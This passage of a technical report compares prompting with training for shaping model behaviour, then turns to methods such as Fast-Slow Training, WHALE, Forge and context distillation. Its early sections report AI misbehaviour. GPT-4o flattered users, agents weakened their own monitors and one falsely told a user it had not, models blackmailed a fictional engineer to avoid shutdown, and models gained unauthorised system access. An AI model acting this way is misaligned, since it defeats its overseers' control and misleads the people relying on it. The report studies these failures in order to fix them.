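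### Why OpenAI edited the prompt and then withdrew the model

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users and agree with them too readily, a failing that researchers call sycophancy. The fault came from the model's training. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the update had added, among other changes, a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check.

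The update had looked good in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users, although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company finished releasing it on Friday, April 25. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, which it said would quickly reduce much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

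OpenAI used the prompt as a stopgap. A prompt edit could reach every user within hours and tell the model to flatter less, but the weights still made it tend to flatter whenever the prompt allowed it. Rolling back to the older version removed that tendency. A deployer who rents a model can roll back only while the supplier still offers the older version, which is a practical reason to test a replacement well before the retirement date.

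### Instructions that agents stretched too far

An agent can also follow its instructions and still do something nobody wanted. In October 2026 OpenAI reported two cases in which its agents had weakened the systems that monitor them for misbehaviour. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) recounts that both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. One treated an earlier instruction not to send messages during a search as a reason to silence security alerts. The other removed its monitor while matching a program to a reference version, and later told the user it had not.

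OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation yet. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off, and had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring.

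The remedy depends on which of these is true. If the agents were too eager, a clear sentence in the system prompt saying that no task justifies changing the monitoring should remove much of the problem. If they tended to evade monitoring, the same sentence might only make them more careful about how they describe their work. The false denial is a reason to take that possibility seriously. A sentence also covers only the systems it names. Nobody wrote the instruction about messages with security alerts in mind, and the next instruction that an agent applies too broadly will probably concern something else. It is safer to keep the monitoring where the agent can't change it, because a prompt can shift a model's behaviour without guaranteeing it, as happens when a prompt sets an order of priority for conflicting instructions. OpenAI says it is working to make monitoring harder for its models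 to disable.

### Training on answers and training on reasons

Alignment training has to prepare a model for situations that its developer didn't foresee, and its record on this is mixed. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines a failure that Anthropic found in 2025, when models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in invented dilemmas, and some blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic had trained Claude 4 for safety almost entirely on ordinary conversations without tools, and the researchers concluded that in an unfamiliar setting the model fell back on what it had learned in pre-training about how AIs behave in stories.

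Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, so some of its good behaviour apparently depended on a single word in the prompt.

The obvious remedy was to train the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did the right thing in similar dilemmas. The table compares these transcripts with other training data for Claude Sonnet 4. The rates are averages over three kinds of test: blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

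| Training data | Approximate size | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | none | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the right action | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the right action and good reasons for it | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same kind of data, more of it | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million tokens | 1% |

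To get transcripts with good reasons, the researchers added an instruction to the system prompt while the model wrote its answers, for example to be open about its uncertainty and opposed to deception. They removed the instruction before training on the transcripts, so the model learned to reason that way without it. The prompt could bring out better answers, but the researchers used it to prepare training data rather than to replace training.

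The advice data are the best evidence that alignment training can carry over to new situations. They consist of conversations in which a person faces a dilemma and the assistant only discusses it, with no tools and no stake in the outcome. Training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that closely resembled the test, and gave the best result on a broader measure of misbehaviour in an automated audit. The quality of the answers mattered most. Without the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, the misbehaviour rate rose to 19 per cent.

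In other experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, which cut its blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. None of the stories targeted the test scenarios. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness, during which the models improved further.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) offer a reason why the same training can carry over well in one model and badly in another. They trained models on documents about their intended character before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could then end up with different values, depending on the documents. The same good answers can fit many principles, and a model's earlier training helps determine which principle it applies to new cases.

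### Where training still fails

Training a model on scenarios that resemble a test can hide a problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas similar to the blackmail scenario, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training relied on the broader methods. The two models would have seemed about equally safe on the blackmail test alone.

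Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents in which later Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models were deliberately run without their usual safeguards against hacking, and Anthropic blames its own operational security in part. It also blames the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task, two faults that alignment training had not removed.

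Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is more pessimistic than Kutasov and colleagues. He writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts, both from Anthropic, can be reconciled. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some kinds of training data generalise, after trying others that hardly did, while Lindsey describes how often the attempts fall short. A developer can't tell in advance which kind of data it has, so it has to test the model on situations unlike the training examples.

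Such tests are becoming harder to interpret. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so its written reasoning may reveal less about why it acted as it did. His team therefore works on methods that inspect a model's activations directly.

Training does well on failures that researchers can already measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods against ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. Each attempt used about 30 minutes of training on a single chip. The best methods greatly reduced the problems, and they also worked on a test the agents had not optimised for, in longer audit conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outdid the methods of 28 experienced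 researchers who had up to eight hours each. But all ten problems already had public tests, and nobody had one for agents that read an instruction about messages as one about security alerts.

### What each method can be trusted with

A prompt can reliably set the tone, role and local rules of a model that already behaves well, and reduce a newly discovered fault while the supplier prepares a better fix. If the supplier's next update makes the refund assistant too effusive, the shop can tell it to stop and see the effect that afternoon. A prompt is an unreliable way to secure behaviour that must withstand hostile text, because that text ends up in the same prompt. The shop's assistant reads whatever customers write, much as Grok read the threads on X.

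Training is better than prompting for behaviour that should hold when no instruction mentions the situation, such as an agent's honesty about what it has just done. How far to trust the trained behaviour depends on how it was tested. If a fault no longer appears in several different tests, it is probably rare in similar situations. A rate of zero on one familiar scenario is much weaker evidence. Even a rate of 1 per cent would produce about five bad decisions a month in an agent that faces 500 such dilemmas in that time.

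The deployer shouldn't rely on prompting or alignment training to prevent the few actions that must never happen. If the shop lets an agent maintain its refund software, the agent's account should have no permission to change the refund limit or the log of its own actions. A person should read that log instead of asking the agent what it did.

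## Does it help to change prompts and weights together?

Kutasov and colleagues used a prompt to prepare training data, and in 2026 several other groups combined prompting and training more closely. Most report that the combination beats either method alone, although Mirtaheri and colleagues gained only about two points by adding GRPO to their best set of transcripts. The result depends heavily on when the prompt and the weights are each changed.

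### Prompts that evolve during training

Tiwari and colleagues built Fast-Slow Training from GEPA and a variant of GRPO. It repeats a short cycle:

1. The program fetches the problems for the next six training steps, usually 32 per step.
2. GEPA runs on a sample of these problems with the model's current weights, starting from the last cycle's prompts. Another model, GPT-5.2, reads the failed attempts and proposes small edits.
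3. GEPA keeps four or eight prompts that do well on different problems.
4. For six steps, the model makes eight attempts at each problem, divided equally among the prompts. Training compares all eight attempts as one group and updates the weights.

The cycle is short because the prompts become outdated as the weights change. Running GEPA every 48 steps instead of every six lowered accuracy from 42.8 to 39.9 per cent on one task and from 22.9 to 20.4 per cent on another.

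The main experiments used models with 8 billion parameters. The table shows how many times fewer steps Fast-Slow Training needed to match the best score of reinforcement learning alone, and the accuracy at which each method would level off.

| Task | Steps saved | Ceiling, reinforcement learning alone | Ceiling, Fast-Slow Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting what a Python function returns (CodeIO) | 3.0 times fewer | 43.0% | 47.4% |
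| Competition mathematics | 1.4 times fewer | 46.4% | 49.2% |
| Finding documents to check a claim (HoVer-hard) | 3.0 times fewer | 17.3% | 25.0% |

Tiwari and colleagues estimated the ceilings by fitting curves to the scores and extending them past the end of training. The estimated gap between them on HoVer-hard is probably too large, because in another of their comparisons reinforcement learning alone reached 19.7 per cent at its best point, above its estimated ceiling. Fast-Slow Training reached 22.9 per cent in that comparison.

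Prompts can speed up learning when the model rarely succeeds at first, as in a puzzle about finding a path through a network. The starting point has 25 branches and only one leads to the goal, so the model nearly always fails early on. If all eight attempts score zero, GRPO has no better attempt to reinforce. With reinforcement learning alone, scores stayed near zero for about 250 steps. GEPA can still learn from the written feedback on a failed path. Its prompts produced a few successes by about step 50, which GRPO could then use to train the weights.

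### When the task changes during training

Tiwari and colleagues also trained a model on HoVer, then CodeIO, then physics questions, for 200 steps each. In the CodeIO stage, reinforcement learning alone gained 2.6 points and Fast-Slow Training gained 21.3.

Forgetting doesn't explain the difference, since every method kept a score of 44 to 46 per cent on HoVer, and replaying old examples didn't help reinforcement learning. Running GEPA once at each change of task raised the final CodeIO score from 20.4 to 34.2 per cent, compared with 40.6 for Fast-Slow Training, so about two-thirds of the advantage came from having a fresh prompt for the new task. But this requires someone to signal the change, whereas Fast-Slow Training adapts its prompts to whatever problems arrive.

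When the tasks came in the reverse order, reinforcement learning alone scored higher than Fast-Slow Training on the last task, HoVer (49.0 per cent against 45.6). Fast-Slow Training still had the higher average over the three tasks (53.1 against 48.8).

### Weights that need their own prompt

Fast-Slow Training produces weights and prompts that depend on each other. On the 221 test problems of HoVer-hard, Tiwari and colleagues paired them in different ways:

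| Weights | Prompt | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Evolved during Fast-Slow Training | 10.6% |
| Fast-Slow Training | Original | 11.6% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | Original | 16.4% |
| Fast-Slow Training | Optimised for the original weights | 17.9% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | Optimised after training | 19.3% |
| Fast-Slow Training | Evolved with these weights | 21.2% |

With so few problems, differences of two or three points are uncertain, but removing the prompt caused a much larger loss. The loss was larger still on CodeIO, where the trained weights scored 43.1 per cent with their prompt and 25.1 per cent without it. Reinforcement learning alone scored 38.1 per cent.

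A deployer therefore has to store and update the prompt and the weights together. Optimising them one after the other avoids this dependence but also loses the benefit of changing them together. When Tiwari and colleagues optimised a prompt once and then trained the weights under it, the result was no better than reinforcement learning alone.

In return, the weights change less. Judged by its predictions, the model stayed up to 70 per cent closer to the original at the same score. This seems to help with later training. A model first trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning alone could then learn almost nothing on HoVer, while one first trained on mathematics with Fast-Slow Training learned it nearly as well as a fresh model.

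### Changing the harness as well

*WHALE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) alternates weight updates with changes to the whole harness, the program around an agent that includes its prompts. The model trains on its own successful attempts for a little over half a pass through the data. Then Claude Opus 4.7 writes three new versions of the harness in each of six rounds, and *WHALE* tests each version on 256 tasks. A version can change the prompts, the format of tool results, the feedback after an error, and the number of turns the agent gets.

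The experiments used Qwen3.5 models with 2 and 4 billion parameters. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| What changes | Search questions | Mathematics | Chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness only | 38.3 | 0.4 | 19.8 |
| Weights only | 38.3 | 15.4 | 22.2 |
| Weights and prompts, alternating | 35.3 | 17.9 | 25.7 |
| Weights fully, then harness fully | 43.0 | 15.6 | not tested |
| Weights and harness, alternating (WHALE) | 48.3 | 24.8 | 29.8 |

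These figures overstate how well every method did, because each is the method's best score on the test questions at any point in its run. The row for weights and prompts is for a version of Fast-Slow Training that uses WHALE's update methods, so it doesn't show how the original would have done.

On the search questions, the harness was the bottleneck. Harness search alone matched the best result of weight training with about 6 per cent as many attempts. The original harness left a lot to fix, though, because it returned a single 200-token passage and stopped the agent after two turns. The better harness raised the share of attempts that found a document containing the answer from 27 to 61 per cent.

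On mathematics, the weights were the limiting factor. The untrained model reasoned for so long that 96 per cent of its answers hit the length limit before stating a result. Harness search tried shorter limits and an extra step to recover a final answer, but the model still reasoned for too long. Training on successful attempts reduced the share of cut-off answers to 31 per cent, because every successful attempt had finished in time.

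A small weight update then made the harness useful. In WHALE's first cycle, harness search after the update raised the share of answers with a readable result from 0.8 to 4.4 per cent in 4,608 attempts. Without an update, ten times as many attempts raised it from zero to 0.6 per cent. Similarly, nearly all the gain in Tiwari and colleagues' mathematics experiment came from the weights. They had started from a model that followed instructions poorly.

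Alternating short phases of harness search and weight training worked better than one long phase of each, apparently because a long phase fits one part too closely to a version of the other that is about to change. After the full weight training on mathematics, 60 rounds of harness search kept raising the score on the search tasks but added only 0.2 points on the test. Phases can also be too short. With only two rounds of search per cycle, the program accepted a harness that had scored well by luck, the model adapted to it, and Kim and colleagues had to stop the run.

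### A prompt until there is enough data

A company can also combine the two in sequence, by starting with a prompt, collecting labelled cases while it is in use, and training a model later. In *LLMs for Now, Fine-Tuning for Later*, Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026) compared large language models with compact models that learn from experts' labels, using five legal and biomedical datasets. The large models did better at the start and just after the data shifted, but the compact models overtook them as labels accumulated.

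The system runs both models, and an automatic switch chooses the prediction of whichever is currently better. In a test on two mental-health data sets with simulated shifts, the switch chose correctly 96 to 98 per cent of the time, and the system did better than either model alone.

An older study by largely the same group gives an idea of how long a team must rely on the prompt while it collects training labels. In *Human Still Wins over LLM*, Lu, Yao and colleagues (2023) trained a model with 220 million parameters on 16 new expert labels at a time. On most tasks it matched GPT-4 after several hundred labels. But on the task of spotting unfair clauses in terms of service, where about 90 per cent of the clauses were harmless, the small model labelled everything harmless for the first 20 rounds, or 320 labels. Current large models would probably be harder to match.

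This would suit the kitchen shop's goodwill refunds, where staff already record their decisions. If the shop later becomes less generous, it can fall back on the large model with an edited prompt until it has enough new decisions to train on.

### Making the missing examples

The shop could also generate examples instead of waiting for them. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (Yuan and Qian, 2026) introduces Forge, a method that keeps the model's weights frozen and develops the prompt and the training data together. An optimiser model uses each failed attempt to revise the prompt, as in GEPA, and also files it under a general type of failure. In one test, an agent had to follow every classical artist on Spotify with at least 16 followers, and missed one because it read only the first page of results. Later it accepted only two of ten payment requests for the same reason.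 Forge filed both failures under incomplete searches.

When the prompt stops improving, Forge writes new tasks for the common types of failure, and a separate agent checks them. The tasks come in four kinds. Suppose the refund assistant had wrongly approved $150. The new tasks might be:

- a $170 refund for a different product, where the same rule applies
- a $150 exchange, where the refund limit doesn't apply
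- one refund of $120 and another of $121, on either side of the limit
- a $150 refund for a customer who quotes the old policy at length

With a Qwen model of 35 billion parameters, Forge raised the average score on eight tests from 55.7 to 72.2 per cent, while GEPA reached 65.3 and ACE, the playbook method, reached 67.3. ACE did better than Forge on IFBench, which tests exact rules about form. The choice of new tasks mattered more than their number. Yuan and Qian's prompt search alone averaged 64.2, and adding tasks based on randomly chosen examples lowered the average to 62.4.

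The tasks were also useful for training weights. Training with GRPO on the original data gave scores of 57, 69 and 43 per cent on three of the tests. With Forge's tasks added, the scores were 65, 73 and 51 per cent after the same number of training steps. Yuan and Qian didn't compare this with adding equally many ordinary examples, so part of the gain may come from having more data. Even so, a company that starts by changing the prompt can end up with tasks it can also use to train the model.

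### Training the prompt into the weights

Once a long prompt works well, context distillation can train the model to act as if the prompt were still there. It uses two copies of a model. The teacher sees the prompt c and the question x, while the student sees only x. The student writes an answer y, and training makes its predictions at every token more like the teacher's. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, minimise

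L(θ) = E[ (1/|y|) Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; θ) ‖ π(· | x, c, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; θ_T) ) ]

where θ is the student's weights, θ_T the teacher's, and |y| the number of tokens in the answer. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σᵥ P(v) · ln( P(v) / Q(v) )

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. To reduce computation, researchers include only the student's most likely tokens. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) uses the same loss to store an agent's experience in its weights, and includes the top 256.

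Suppose the student is about to state the refund limit. It gives "$200" a probability of 0.9 and "$120" a probability of 0.1. The teacher, which has the new policy in its context, gives them probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95. The divergence is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.05) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.95), or about 2.38. If training moves the student's probabilities to 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence drops to about 0.02.

Earlier versions trained the student on answers the teacher wrote. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) explains that, in use, the student may begin an answer in a way the teacher never would, and this training gives it no practice continuing from there. If the student writes the practice answers itself, the teacher's predictions correct its actual mistakes.

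Ye and colleagues compared both versions with simply keeping the prompt. In the mathematics and game tasks, the prompt contained lessons a model had written from earlier attempts. In the other two tasks, it was an optimised system prompt. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Model and task | No prompt | With the prompt | Distilled from the teacher's answers | Distilled from the student's answers |
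|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 75.0 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 80.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, a grid game | 6.3 | 31.4 | 35.2 | 38.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical questions | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, spotting harmful posts | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |

The distilled models did better than the same models reading the prompt. This may be because training averages over thousands of the teacher's predictions, so the teacher's occasional errors partly cancel out. Side effects were small. On a general test of instruction-following, the two Qwen models lost 0.5 and 0.6 points when trained on their own answers, and 0.9 and 1.9 points when trained on the teacher's.

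### New documents without new questions

This procedure needs training questions. *RoDeL* (2026) describes the usual solution for a single document. A model writes questions about the document, the teacher answers them with the document in context, and an adapter learns to give the same answers without the document. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) notes that nobody has to collect training data, because the same model plays both roles.

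*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) introduces DiSC, a method that uses no questions. It splits a document between sentences. The teacher predicts a sentence after reading everything before it, and the student is trained to match those predictions without reading that earlier text.

The tests of DiSC used 5,000 invented news articles and about 3,200 biomedical documents. Ordinary fine-tuning on a set of these documents lowered Qwen2.5-7B's scores by nearly 15 points on instruction-following and more than 25 on mathematics. DiSC kept both losses under 5 points, and the model learned more from the documents. Fine-tuning did the most damage to the skills that post-training had improved most, with a correlation of about 0.9. This looks like the cross-stage forgetting that Wu and colleagues described.

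### What distillation loses

Once a prompt is distilled into a model's weights, no one can read or edit it as text. If the shop distils a policy with a $120 limit and then lowers the limit to $100, it can put the new number in the prompt, but the model may still apply the limit it was trained on, just as it may keep using a function the old way when given new documentation.

Distillation also trains the student to match the teacher's behaviour rather than to succeed at the task. Tiwari and colleagues replaced the reinforcement learning in their method, Fast-Slow Training, with distillation from the evolved prompts. The student did better than the original model with a prompt, but levelled off well below the full method.

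*P²O* (2026) keeps the reward and still removes the prompt. On hard problems, the model makes its attempts with an added template, but training treats them as answers to the question without the template. Otherwise, the model may keep needing it.

### Costs and access

Fast-Slow Training matched the best score of reinforcement learning with 51 per cent fewer attempts on CodeIO and HoVer-hard and 16 per cent fewer on mathematics. GEPA added 18 to 48 per cent to the attempts per step, but the method needed fewer steps. The calls to GPT-5.2 cost less than $10 per run. On CodeIO a step took 329 seconds instead of 163, but reaching the same score took only about two-thirds of the time.

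For a model with 8 billion parameters, a thousand such steps take 91 hours on eight chips, which costs about $1,100 to $2,200 at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. A model with 100 billion active parameters would need more than ten times the computing. WHALE used between 380,000 and 720,000 attempts to reach its scores on search and mathematics, not counting the work of Claude Opus 4.7.

Distilling a system prompt takes far less compute. Ye and colleagues trained on 6,400 answers of at most 512 tokens each, or at most 3.3 million tokens in total. By the break-even calculation, distillation is worthwhile when a long prompt stays the same over a great many calls.

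A company that rents a closed model can't use most of these methods, because all but Forge change the weights of some model. Distillation with this loss also needs the teacher's probabilities for many possible tokens at every step. Fast-Slow Training and WHALE need a program or a judge that can score hundreds of thousands of attempts, so they don't suit tasks where success takes a week to measure, like the shop's new performance target. The shop could still use Forge with its rented model, or keep that model and train a small one alongside it, as Lu and colleagues did.
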